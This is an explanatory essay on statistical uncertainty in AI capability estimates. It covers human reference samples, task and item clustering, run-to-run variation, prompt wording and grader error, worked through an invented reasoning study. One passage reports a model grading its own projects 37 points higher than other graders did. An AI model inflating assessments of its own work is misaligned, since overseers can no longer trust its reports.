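# Uncertainty in AI capability estimates based on a finite human sample and a finite task suite

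## What a faculty-level capability estimate is

A capability estimate is a number, inferred from test results, that expresses how able an AI system is. A faculty-level estimate covers a broad cognitive ability, such as reasoning, memory or attention, which psychologists measure with many different tasks because no single task captures it. The estimate can be given as a percentile standing, which is the percentage of the human population that the system outperforms. Evaluators cannot test the whole population, so they give the same tasks to a limited number of people, the human reference sample, and count how many score below the system.

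Suppose an evaluator reports that a system is at the 75th percentile in reasoning, because 150 of the 200 people tested scored lower. Another 200 people from the same population might easily have produced a count of 144 or 157. A different set of reasoning tasks might have raised or lowered the system's percentile. The system would also have answered some questions differently on a second attempt, because language models generate their output partly at random. No amount of repetition would settle some other doubts, such as whether the tasks reward fast reading as much as reasoning, or whether the people were trying very hard.

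### Google DeepMind's protocol

In March 2026, a team at Google DeepMind proposed a general procedure for making such estimates to track progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the breadth of human ability. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) starts from ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that each draw on several of the eight. The definitions specify what a system can accomplish, but not how it does so.

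The evaluator first tests the system on a task suite with several tasks for each faculty. The tasks should target specific abilities and vary in difficulty and format, since a quirk of one format can raise or lower scores for both people and machines. They should also be kept private so that the answers don't appear in any system's training data, and an independent third party should audit both tasks and results. Next, a large sample of people completes the same tasks with the same instructions, response format and tools. The system's percentile depends on the population this sample represents. Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults with at least upper secondary education, the equivalent of a US high-school degree. They reason that real-world work calls on abilities that people usually develop fully only in adulthood and sharpen through schooling.

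The last step is a cognitive profile, which shows the percentage of the human sample that the system outperforms in each faculty. On this reading, a system below the human median in even one faculty has a significant weakness. A system above the median in all ten faculties matches at least half the sample in each, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten matches almost everyone. Burnell and colleagues considered a stricter test, beating the best person in the sample on every faculty, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. The 99th percentile is also hard to measure, because the top one percent of a sample of 200 is only two people.

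To rate people and systems on a faculty, the evaluator needs one overall score for each. The simplest method is to pool the task results. Burnell and colleagues suggest that an item-response model, which estimates each test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty together, could be more robust. They also prefer to test the whole system, including its tools, rather than try to isolate the underlying model, and they accept that the score then depends partly on the software around the model. That software can change the score greatly. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) cites two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments. The model scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning state between requests. The evaluator therefore needs to specify which system an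 estimate describes, including the software, before anyone can discuss the estimate's error.

On error itself, Burnell and colleagues call it important to quantify the uncertainty around each capability estimate, and they name these sources:

- Task quality. Poor prompts, or too little variety among the tasks, make results less informative.
- Construct validity, or whether the tasks measure the faculty they are supposed to measure.
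- Stochasticity. The same system can give wildly different results when it repeats the same task, above all on tasks with many steps.

This list omits the number of people tested. Burnell and colleagues leave room for it by referring to "at least three main sources" of uncertainty, and they warn elsewhere that no practical sample is likely to capture the full scope of human capabilities. But an evaluator who followed the list as printed would attach no sampling error to the human side of the comparison, even though the percentile depends on people's performance as much as on the system's. Burnell and colleagues also do not specify how large a "large sample" should be, or how to turn the sources of uncertainty into an interval.

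The profiles in their paper are of hypothetical systems, and no human results under the protocol appear to be public as of early December 2026. When Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, they invited outside researchers to build the missing tests through a contest with $200,000 in prizes. The contest left out reasoning and covered the five areas where they saw the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

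*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a related benchmark that Google DeepMind published in November 2026, shares three authors with the protocol. It tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts of a kind most people can answer. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated runs and closely related versions of a prompt. The paper gives 95% confidence intervals for the gap between what a model can do at least once and what it does every time. These results are good evidence that stochasticity belongs on the list. However, the benchmark measures reliability on easy tasks, not a system's rank within a representative sample of adults.

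### A score without a reference sample

Several months before the protocol appeared, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) divided general intelligence into ten parts in *A Definition of AGI*. They based the division on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists derived from over a century of statistical work on test scores. Each part is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 would mean that an AI matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. GPT-5 received full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, 7 out of 10 in on-the-spot reasoning, and 0 in long-term memory storage.

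These percentages are shares of a checklist. A score of 57% does not place GPT-5 above 57% of people, and the total involves no count of people whom the system beat. (Percentages with yet another denominator are in circulation too: AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels, which is a percentage of levels.)

Hendrycks and colleagues present both totals as single numbers, without intervals. Their website for the definition did the same in August 2026, and still showed only those two models. An interval should have covered the choice of questions within each part, the variation between runs, and graders' judgment, which they expect to differ from person to person. It would not need to cover sampling error from people, because the total includes no human sample, or from the choice of parts, because the ten parts make up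 the whole definition. Hendrycks and colleagues also concede that their equal weights are one option among many, and more testing would not settle which weights are right. If long-term memory storage counted double, GPT-5's total would drop from 57% to about 52% (57 points out of 110). If speed were left out, it would rise to 60% (54 out of 90).

### The running example

The following study is invented to make the calculations concrete. To measure reasoning, an evaluator assembles a suite of 8 tasks with 50 items each, for a total of 400 items. An item is a single question that receives one score. Each of 200 sampled adults answers every item. Their mean accuracy is 0.62, so the average person gets 248 items right. The standard deviation between people, which measures how far individuals typically lie from that average, is 0.12, or 48 items.

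The system attempts all 400 items in each of 5 runs, and its mean accuracy over the runs is 0.70. That is higher than the accuracy of 150 of the 200 adults, so the system's estimated percentile standing is 75%.

It matters that every adult completes the whole suite. *CogBattery* (2026), which compares 54 language models with people on 13 tasks, uses human data from each task's own source study. This is a sensible way to save effort, but when different people completed different tasks, nobody has a score for the whole suite. An evaluator can then rank the system on each task but not directly on the faculty.

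In the invented example, the system's accuracy of 0.70 is 0.08 above the human mean, or two thirds of a standard deviation. If human scores follow a bell curve, about 75% of people score below the system, which matches the count. Many people have scores close to the system's, so a small change in its accuracy can shift the share of people it outperforms by several percentage points. On the same curve, it would outperform about 69% of people at an accuracy of 0.68 and about 80% at 0.72.

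### Sampling error and bias in small numbers

A population is everything a claim is about, and a sample is the part of it that the evaluator has observed. In the invented study, the human population is all adults with the required schooling, and the sample is 200 of them. The 8 tasks are likewise a sample of all the reasoning tasks someone could have written, and the 5 runs are a sample of all the runs the system could have produced.

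The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and its true value that comes from sampling. For the mean of n people drawn at random, it is the standard deviation between people divided by the square root of n:

standard error = 0.12 / √200 ≈ 0.0085

With 50 people the standard error would be 0.017, and with 800 people 0.0042. Halving it takes four times as many people. The standard error is easy to confuse with the standard deviation, 0.12, which describes how much people differ from one another. Testing more people does not make them more alike. The standard error of 0.0085 describes how far the average of 200 such people is likely to be from the average of everyone.

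For an average over a reasonably large sample, a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the average, here from 0.603 to 0.637. If many evaluators each tested a fresh 200 adults and calculated an interval in this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true population mean. Any one interval either contains it or does not. The interval applies only to the mean. Individual scores vary more widely, and about 95% of them would fall between roughly 0.38 and 0.86.

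Someone who only wants to know whether average human accuracy is at least 0.60 can calculate a lower bound instead of a two-sided interval. A lower bound is the value that the true quantity exceeds with a stated confidence. For 95% confidence the multiplier is 1.645, so the bound is 0.62 − 1.645 × 0.0085 ≈ 0.606. This is slightly higher than the bottom of the two-sided interval because the whole 5% chance of a miss is now on one side instead of being split between two.

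Formulas like these exist for averages and some other simple quantities. The bootstrap is more general and replaces the formula with repeated random draws from the data. For example, suppose five invented people have accuracies of 0.48, 0.55, 0.62, 0.69 and 0.76. Their mean is 0.62, and a system with an accuracy of 0.70 outperforms four of them, which gives it a standing of 80%. The bootstrap draws five scores at random from these five, putting each one back before drawing the next. One draw might give 0.55, 0.55, 0.69, 0.76 and 0.48, with a mean of 0.606 and a standing of 80% for the system. The next might give 0.76, 0.62, 0.76, 0.69 and 0.62, with a mean of 0.69 and a standing of 60%. A computer repeats this thousands of times. The standard deviation of the resulting means estimates their standard error, and the range of the middle 95% of them is an approximate 95% confidence interval.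 The same calculations can be done for the standings, or for any other number that can be computed from each draw.

Five people are too few for the bootstrap to work well. It gives a standard error of about 0.044 for their mean, while the formula gives 0.050. With 200 people, the two methods differ by only a quarter of one percent. A more basic limitation is harder to fix with a larger sample, because the bootstrap can only draw from people already in the sample. If the population includes people who score 0.95 and the sample does not, no bootstrap draw will include one.

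The errors discussed so far are random. They raise an estimate in one study, lower it in another, and shrink as the sample grows. Bias shifts the estimate in the same direction every time. Suppose the web page used in the invented study fails to save each adult's last 4 answers in each task and scores them as wrong. If those items are about as hard as the rest, everyone loses 8% of their correct answers and mean human accuracy appears to be 0.57. The system, which does not use the page, still scores 0.70, so its apparent standing rises from 75% to about 88%. The confidence interval for the human mean would run from about 0.555 to 0.586 and miss the true value of 0.62. Testing 20,000 adults on the same faulty page would shrink the interval to a tenth of its width, but it would still be centered near 0.57.

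The sources of error that Burnell and colleagues name include both random error and bias. Stochasticity is mostly random error, and more runs reduce it. A suite that measures the wrong ability is biased however many items it contains. Task quality can contribute both kinds of error, since a narrow choice of tasks can come from chance or from a consistent slant in how the designers work. The error from testing only 200 people is random if the evaluator recruited them at random, and the evaluator can estimate it from the data already collected.

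## Uncertainty from the choice of tasks

The invented system answered 70% of its 400 reasoning items correctly. Before putting an interval around that number, the evaluator has to decide whether the claim is about these 400 items or about all items like them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-3 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a system does on the items in a test, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of items that the test represents.

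The average of 0.70 estimates both benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, but with different amounts of error. Benchmark accuracy is defined on a fixed set of items, so the only source of error is variation in the system's answers from run to run. If the system always gave the same answers, a single run would give its benchmark accuracy exactly. The estimate of generalized accuracy has a second source of error, the choice of items, so its interval has to be wider.

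Keller and colleagues compared benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy on results from 22 language models. According to NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the work, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but not in generalized accuracy. The summary also notes that evaluators often divide the standard deviation of the item scores by the square root of the number of items. This makes the interval for benchmark accuracy too wide, because it counts differences between items as uncertainty even though the items are fixed.

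A claim about a faculty, such as "75th percentile in reasoning", concerns generalized accuracy, because other items could have measured the faculty just as well. Benchmark accuracy is enough if the evaluator only wants to report that the system got more of these 400 items right than 150 of the 200 adults did.

### Independent items and clustered items

To calculate the error from the choice of items, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats them as random draws from a hypothetical, infinite "super-population" of questions. If the draws are independent and each item is simply right or wrong, the standard error depends only on the accuracy p and the number of items n:

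standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.70 × 0.30 / 400) ≈ 0.023

Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.70 plus or minus about 4.5 percentage points. (The invented system's item scores are averages over five runs, so they can be fractions. Miller notes that the formula then tends to overstate the error.)

Independence fails when items come in groups. If ten questions concern the same passage of text, a system that misreads the passage may get most of them wrong, and the ten answers carry less information than ten answers about ten passages. Such a group is a cluster. Miller's clustered standard error adds a term for it:

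clustered standard error = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, sᵢ is the score on item i, and s̄ is the mean score. The sum runs over every item i and every other item j in the same cluster. When two scores are on the same side of the mean, the product of their deviations from it is positive and the standard error grows. If scores within clusters are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the ordinary standard error remains. If all the items in a cluster always succeed or fail together, each cluster counts as one observation.

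Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language account of Miller's paper, reports that clustered standard errors on popular tests can be over three times the naive ones. That figure comes from DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions in 588 clusters, where Miller found a ratio of 3.05. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, DROP's questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems in ten languages each, and 1.10 on RACE-H, a reading test with only three or four questions per passage.

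### Items nested within tasks

The invented reasoning suite has a cluster structure too, since its 400 items belong to 8 tasks. One task might consist of number series and another of logical puzzles, and a system may be much better at one than the other. The error of the overall mean then has two parts, which are easiest to add as variances (a variance is the square of a standard deviation):

variance of the mean = between-task variance / number of tasks + within-task variance / number of items

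Suppose the system's true accuracy varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.12, so that the between-task variance is 0.0144. Scores of right or wrong with a mean of 0.70 have a total variance of 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21, which leaves about 0.196 within tasks. The calculation is:

0.0144 / 8 + 0.196 / 400 = 0.00180 + 0.00049 = 0.00229

The standard error is the square root of this, about 0.048, or twice the naive figure. Eight tasks are too few to estimate the spread between tasks precisely, so the 95% interval uses a multiplier from the t distribution. With 7 degrees of freedom (the number of tasks minus one), the multiplier is 2.365 instead of 1.96. The interval is 0.70 plus or minus about 0.11, or roughly 0.59 to 0.81.

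If every task has the same number of items, the evaluator can treat the eight task accuracies as eight observations and doesn't need to separate the two variances. Suppose the accuracies are 0.48, 0.56, 0.64, 0.70, 0.74, 0.78, 0.82 and 0.88. Their mean is 0.70 and their standard deviation is 0.134, which already includes the noise from having only 50 items per task. Dividing the standard deviation by √8 and multiplying by 2.365 again gives about 11 points.

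Miller's clustered formula, which uses a multiplier of 1.96, would give only 8.7 points for the same eight accuracies. The formula is meant for tests with many clusters, and Miller's three real examples have between 250 and 1,045.

Tasks matter so much here even though two items from the same task are only weakly correlated, at 0.0144 / 0.21, or about 0.07. Each item shares its task with 49 others, and together these small correlations reduce the precision of the 400 items to that of about 92 independent ones.

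Adding more items per task barely reduces the uncertainty, because it shrinks only the second term, which is already the smaller one. The table shows the invented suite with the same variances but different numbers of tasks and items.

| Tasks | Items per task | Total items | 95% interval around 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50 | 400 | ±11.3 points |
| 8 | 100 | 800 | ±10.7 points |
| 8 | 500 | 4,000 | ±10.2 points |
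| 16 | 25 | 400 | ±7.9 points |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | ±5.9 points |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | ±4.5 points |

Using ten times as many items narrows the interval by about one point, and an unlimited number would still leave it at 10.0 points. Spreading the original 400 items over 16 tasks narrows it far more. In the last row, every item is its own task, so the naive figure of 4.5 points is correct.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, derive the same result for rankings of AI agents. They study items grouped into benchmarks, which correspond to tasks here. In their formula, adding items cannot remove the error from models being better at some benchmarks than at others. They measure reliability as the share of variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between models. They project that spreading the same total number of items over nine benchmarks instead of one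 would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Their calculation leaves out the effort of setting up additional benchmarks, which matters in practice because designing a new kind of reasoning task is usually harder than writing another 50 items for an old one.

### New items or new tasks

The figure of 11 points applies to claims about new tasks. An evaluator could make a narrower claim about new items from the same eight tasks. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a paper on model leaderboards, draws this distinction for resampling methods such as the bootstrap. The evaluator should resample items separately within each source if a new version of the benchmark would keep the same mix of sources, but should resample whole sources if items from one source share features that shift their results together.

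In the invented suite, treating the eight tasks as fixed removes the between-task term and leaves a standard error of about 0.022, which gives an interval of plus or minus 4.3 points. The naive interval of 4.5 points is therefore roughly correct for a claim about these eight tasks, but evaluators usually want to make a broader claim.

The narrower claim would be reasonable if the eight tasks defined reasoning, just as ten parts make up Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI. It does not fit Google DeepMind's protocol, in which Burnell and colleagues ask for varied tasks as evidence about a broader ability. A report of the narrow interval should therefore use the label "accuracy on these eight kinds of task" rather than "accuracy in reasoning".

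Both intervals are for the system's accuracy, not its percentile among people. On the human bell curve, accuracies of 0.59 and 0.81 fall at about the 40th and 94th percentiles. But a harder set of tasks would probably lower people's scores as well as the system's, so the system's percentile might change much less than this.

### Intervals for small tests

The multiplier of 1.96 relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, examined how well this approximation works with few scores. They simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 independent items, using 100 true accuracies drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 and 200 datasets for each accuracy and test size. They then measured the coverage of each kind of interval, which is the percentage of intervals that contained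 the true accuracy.

With 100 items, 95% normal-approximation intervals covered the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse on smaller tests. Much of the shortfall comes from perfect scores and scores of zero. In both cases p(1 − p) is zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point at 100% or 0%. When all true accuracies are equally likely, the chance of getting all n items right or all wrong is 2/(n + 1). That is 50% with 3 items, 18% with 10 and 2% with 100, so on a three-item test the normal interval misses the true accuracy at least half the time.

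The bootstrap has the same weakness, because resampling a set of all-correct answers can only produce more all-correct sets. Bowyer and colleagues also found its coverage poor. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) ran newer simulations with 15 to 100 items and strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items.

For independent items scored right or wrong, Bowyer and colleagues recommend one of two replacements. Arawjo also recommends the first, the Wilson interval:

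(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

This moves the center of the interval slightly toward 50% and keeps its width above zero. The second is a Bayesian interval. It starts with all accuracies from 0 to 1 equally likely, updates on the results, and covers the middle 95% of the updated distribution. For k correct answers out of n, that distribution is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), which standard software can evaluate.

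If a system gets 44 of 50 items right on one hypothetical task, the normal interval runs from 0.79 to 0.97 and the Wilson interval from 0.76 to 0.94. If it gets all 50 right, the normal interval shrinks to the single point 1.00, while the Wilson and Bayesian intervals both start at about 0.93.

These replacements hardly matter for the whole suite. With 280 of 400 items right, the Wilson interval is 0.653 to 0.743 and the normal interval is 0.655 to 0.745. Neither accounts for the choice of the eight tasks, so both are less than half as wide as they should be for a claim about reasoning. Following the advice on small samples does not correct this larger error.

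Bowyer and colleagues also simulated tests with clustered items. The tests had 2, 6, 20 or 60 clusters of five items each, according to an earlier version of the paper. Neither the simple nor the clustered normal interval had the right coverage on the smaller tests. Only a Bayesian model with a separate accuracy for each cluster did well at every test size.

That comparison favors the Bayesian model somewhat, because the simulated data came from the same model and the same starting assumptions. Bowyer and colleagues also tested data that violated the assumptions about overall accuracy, and the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the normal ones. However, their default settings assume that clustering is probably very strong, with a median correlation of about 0.59 between items in a cluster. Under those settings, the probability of a correlation as low as the 0.07 in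 the invented suite is only about one in a million. An evaluator who used this method on that suite would need to change the settings, or the interval would probably be too wide.

The t interval over the eight task accuracies is simpler, and it is defensible as long as the accuracies don't cluster near 0 or 1. But Arawjo's software doesn't report statistics for fewer than 15 observations, and by that standard a suite of eight tasks is too small to support a claim about new tasks, however many items it has. The cutoff is partly a matter of convenience, and an interval of plus or minus 11 points is more informative than none, but eight tasks are too few to establish whether the right figure is 10 or 12.

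### Designers do not choose tasks at random

All the formulas for generalized accuracy treat the tasks or items as random draws, but in practice designers choose them. They write the tasks that occur to them, keep those they can score, and drop those that seem too easy or too strange. There is no list of all possible reasoning tasks to draw from. One could object that the 11-point interval therefore describes an imaginary experiment.

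*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) is a benchmark of 100 programming assignments. Each assignment receives one score, so it counts as an item in this report. Seven models attempted every assignment five times. The 95% intervals were ±0.4 to ±1.9 points for run-to-run variation and ±3.3 to ±5.5 points for the choice of assignments. The wider intervals are meant to show how much a score would change on "a different but equally reasonable set of tasks".

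The assignment writers were freelance engineers from one network, and their instructions encouraged them to combine two kinds of work in each assignment, because assignments with only one kind were usually too easy. Thirty-nine engineers contributed, but after quality checks and selection for difficulty, all 100 assignments came from 17 of them. At best, the intervals describe what would happen if similar engineers followed the same procedure again. They may be too narrow even for that, because the calculation treats the 100 assignments as independent. Assignments by the same engineer may resemble each other, in which case there are only 17 clusters.

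I think the objection limits the interval's meaning but does not make the interval useless. The population can be the set of tasks that the same design process might have produced. Hardy and colleagues accept a similar limit when they write that generalizing to new benchmark-like tasks does not show that a benchmark represents all real-world uses. An evaluator who takes this view should report who wrote the tasks, what instructions they had, and which tasks they rejected, because otherwise readers cannot tell what population the interval refers to.

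The interval also indicates how much the result depends on the designers' choice of tasks. The invented system scores 0.48 on one task and 0.88 on another, and the designers considered both to be tests of reasoning. Leaving out either task would have changed the overall accuracy, whether or not the tasks were a random sample. A wide interval is therefore a credible warning that the result depends on the choice of tasks, but a narrow one is less reassuring, because eight tasks from the same team can produce similar scores and share the same bias.

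Such a slant is a bias, so the interval does not account for it and a larger suite will not remove it. In a simulation in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026), AI responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to be sampled as other responses, but the analysis treated the samples as random. The resulting 95% intervals contained the true average satisfaction much less than 95% of the time.

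Suppose the designers of the invented suite tend to choose tasks on which the system scores 5 points lower than on reasoning tasks in general. With 8 tasks, the 95% interval is so wide that it would still contain the system's true reasoning accuracy about 85% of the time. With 80 tasks of 50 items each, the interval would shrink to about ±3 points and contain the true value only about 10% of the time.

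The effect of selecting hard tasks on a system's percentile standing depends on how hard those tasks are for people. If they are equally hard for everyone, human scores fall too and the standing may hardly change. If designers discard tasks because they are easy for current AI systems, the system's standing falls. Difficulty for people does not reliably predict difficulty for AI systems. On GPQA-Diamond, NIST found only a weak relationship between the difficulty labels that question writers assigned and how hard the questions were for the 22 models.

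Evaluators can bring the design process closer to random sampling by defining in advance which kinds of task count as reasoning, collecting many more candidates than they need, and choosing the suite from them at random. They can also have several teams write tasks independently and treat each team as a cluster. The interval then widens to reflect differences in taste between the teams, but it does not reflect any slant that all the teams share.

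## Uncertainty from repeated runs, prompts and graders

Suppose the five runs of the invented system had accuracies of 0.685, 0.692, 0.700, 0.708 and 0.715. The items were the same in every run, so these differences come from randomness in the system's output, and averaging over more runs reduces that error. But all five runs also used the same instructions and grader. Different wording might have raised all five scores by two percentage points, and a stricter grader might have lowered them all. Another fifty runs with the same instructions and grader would reveal neither error.

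### Run-to-run variation

Repeated runs can differ because a language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random. At a "temperature" setting of zero, it always takes the most probable token, but rounding on parallel hardware and the grouping of requests on servers still change the output. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models on 500 software-repair tasks, with two kinds of supporting software and ten runs per configuration. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the variation was no smaller at temperature zero. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text, after which the models pursued different solutions.

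In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) had AI agents operate specialist scientific models and ran each agent configuration five times. On three of their four tasks, among runs that clearly beat a trivial answer, differences between configurations explained 46% of the variance in scores. The other 54% was variation between runs of the same configuration. The 46% is also the reliability of a single run. Averaging five runs raises reliability to 5 × 0.46 / (1 + 4 × 0.46), or about 0.81, which fits their conclusion that about five runs are enough on average to distinguish configurations.

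Five is not a general rule, though. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), OpenAI's Astra model attempted 50 computer-use tasks five times each and got the same partial-credit score every time on 48 of them.

Run-to-run variation also matters less for the average of a large suite than for a single task. Suppose that the invented system's repeated answers to the same item have a variance of 0.060. The standard error is then √(0.060 / 400), or 0.012, for one run of 400 items and 0.0055 for the average of five runs. An interval for the five-run average that counted only this error would be plus or minus 1.1 points. More runs would narrow it further, but they would not reduce the error from the choice of questions, as Wang (2025) notes in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*.

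### Different wordings of the instructions

Rewording a prompt can raise or lower a system's accuracy across all items, and it can also turn some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right. The changes on individual items partly cancel over a large suite, but the general shift remains however many items the suite has.

Large effects of wording on individual problems do not necessarily mean large effects on a model's average score. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, reworded benchmark problems about 20 times each without changing the correct answers, and tested eight fairly small open-weight models. Phi-4 solved 93.4% of a set of school mathematics problems in their original wording, 99.2% in at least one wording, and 38.2% in every wording. The last figure counts a problem as failed if the model fails any one rewording, so the 61-point gap between the last two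 figures does not mean that the model's total score would change by close to that much from one wording to another.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, measured total scores on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The worst of their paraphrases lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by about 0.4% on average and that of GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, by about 5.7%. Typing errors and odd spacing lowered scores by 6.5% and 9.3%. Romanou and colleagues ran each version once, so these drops include some run-to-run variation.

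The estimated error due to prompts depends on which wordings count as equivalent. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gave models the multiple-choice test MMLU with four prompts, and average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses ran on until they were cut off. If Messing had kept that prompt and marked those responses wrong, the share of the error due to prompts would have risen from 2.7% to 70%. The higher figure would have reflected the faulty prompt more than the models' sensitivity to wording.

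The effect of wording also depends on what the test measures. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, gave 12 models a psychological test of creativity that asks for unusual uses of a plastic bottle. They collected 100 responses from each model to each of ten prompts. Prompts explained 36% of the variance in originality, and repeated runs explained 11%. For the number of ideas, prompts explained 4% and repeated runs 34%. Some prompts encouraged creativity, so the 36% is probably higher than it would be for neutral rewordings. Still, an evaluator cannot assume that a figure from one kind of task or score applies to another.

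### Grader error

Software can mark items that have an answer key with almost no grader error. Open-ended answers need a person or a language model to judge them, and that judge can be inconsistent, too strict, too lenient, or biased toward certain systems.

Inconsistency is the easiest grading error to reduce, because the grader can mark the same answer again and the marks can be averaged. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash graded 435 geometry exams four times, using a detailed checklist. Almost half the students got the same total every time. Across the four gradings, the AI's marks differed from human marks by an average of 1.88 to 2.01 points out of 40, and averaging the gradings reduced the difference only to 1.87. Most of the disagreement was therefore systematic, so regrading could not remove it.

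Differences in strictness can be much larger. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models, mostly from 2025 and early 2026, score 977 Portuguese essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The strictest and most lenient graders were 219 points apart on average, although all 12 models' scores correlated about equally well with human scores. Replacing a grader with a newer version shifted scores by up to 133 points. If the grader changed between scoring the people and scoring the AI system, an evaluator could mistake such a shift for a difference in ability.

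If the same version grades everyone, strictness matters less for a percentile. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a grader by its sensitivity, the probability of accepting a correct answer, and its specificity, the probability of rejecting a wrong one. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the share of answers marked correct is:

0.9 × accuracy + 0.3 × (1 − accuracy)

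The hypothetical system's score rises from 0.70 to 0.72, and the human average rises from 0.62 to 0.672. The gap shrinks from 8 points to under 5, but the differences between people shrink in the same proportion, so the system's rank hardly changes. If the system's wrong answers are so fluent that the grader accepts 40% of them, but still accepts 30% of people's, the system's score rises to 0.75 and its standing rises from 75% to about 86%, ignoring chance errors in grading.

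Graders treat systems differently. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), seven models graded one another's work. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its own final projects 37 percentage points higher than the other six graders did on average, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored its own 7 points lower. For *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a second AI grader checked pass-or-fail results on laboratory designs and agreed with 97% of those for Kimi K3 but only 84% of those for GPT-6.1 Sol.

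An evaluator can estimate a grader's sensitivity and specificity from answers that people have also marked, and use those estimates to correct the scores. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that applying the same correction to several systems can mislead when the grader's error rates differ between them. By the same reasoning, a percentile study needs one human-marked sample of people's answers and another of the system's answers.

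### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory is a method from educational measurement for estimating how much each of these sources contributes and how much error a planned study would have. Researchers developed it for exams, where a student's mark depends on the questions and the examiner as well as on the student. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) explains how to apply it to language model scores in four steps.

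1. Choose the object of measurement, the thing whose differences the scores should reveal. In a percentile study these are the test-takers, both the people and the system.
2. List the conditions that could acceptably have been otherwise, such as items, prompt wordings, graders and runs. A wording that changes what the test asks for does not belong on the list.
3. Run a pilot that crosses the conditions, so that every item appears with every prompt, several times each. From the results, estimate a variance component for each condition, which is the part of the variation in scores that it causes.
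4. Project the error of possible designs by dividing each component by the number of conditions that the design would average over.

In the third step, the run component comes from the spread of repeated answers to the same item under the same prompt. The prompt component comes from differences between the prompts' average scores, after subtracting the differences that runs and items would produce by chance. Standard software for mixed-effects models estimates all the components together.

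For one system with N items, V prompt wordings and R runs of each combination, the fourth step uses this formula, a shorter version of Messing's:

variance of the mean = σ²(item) / N + σ²(prompt) / V + σ²(item × prompt) / (N × V) + σ²(run) / (N × V × R)

The term σ²(item × prompt) is the variance from items that are easier under one wording and harder under another. Only the last term contains R, so more runs reduce only that term. More items do not reduce the prompt term.

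Suppose a pilot of the invented reasoning study gives components of 0.120 for items, 0.016 for item × prompt and 0.060 for runs. These add up to the within-task variance of 0.196 that the earlier calculations used. The pilot also gives 0.0004 for prompts, which means that a change of wording typically shifts total accuracy by two points. For the actual design of 400 items, one prompt and five runs, the calculation is:

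0.120 / 400 + 0.0004 / 1 + 0.016 / 400 + 0.060 / 2,000 = 0.00030 + 0.00040 + 0.00004 + 0.00003 = 0.00077

The standard error, the square root of the variance, is 0.028, so the 95% interval is plus or minus 5.4 points. The prompt component is the largest term here because it isn't divided by anything, although it looked negligible in the pilot. The table shows other designs with the same components.

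| Items | Prompts | Runs per prompt | Answers needed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 1 | 400 | ±5.8 points |
| 400 | 1 | 5 | 2,000 | ±5.4 points |
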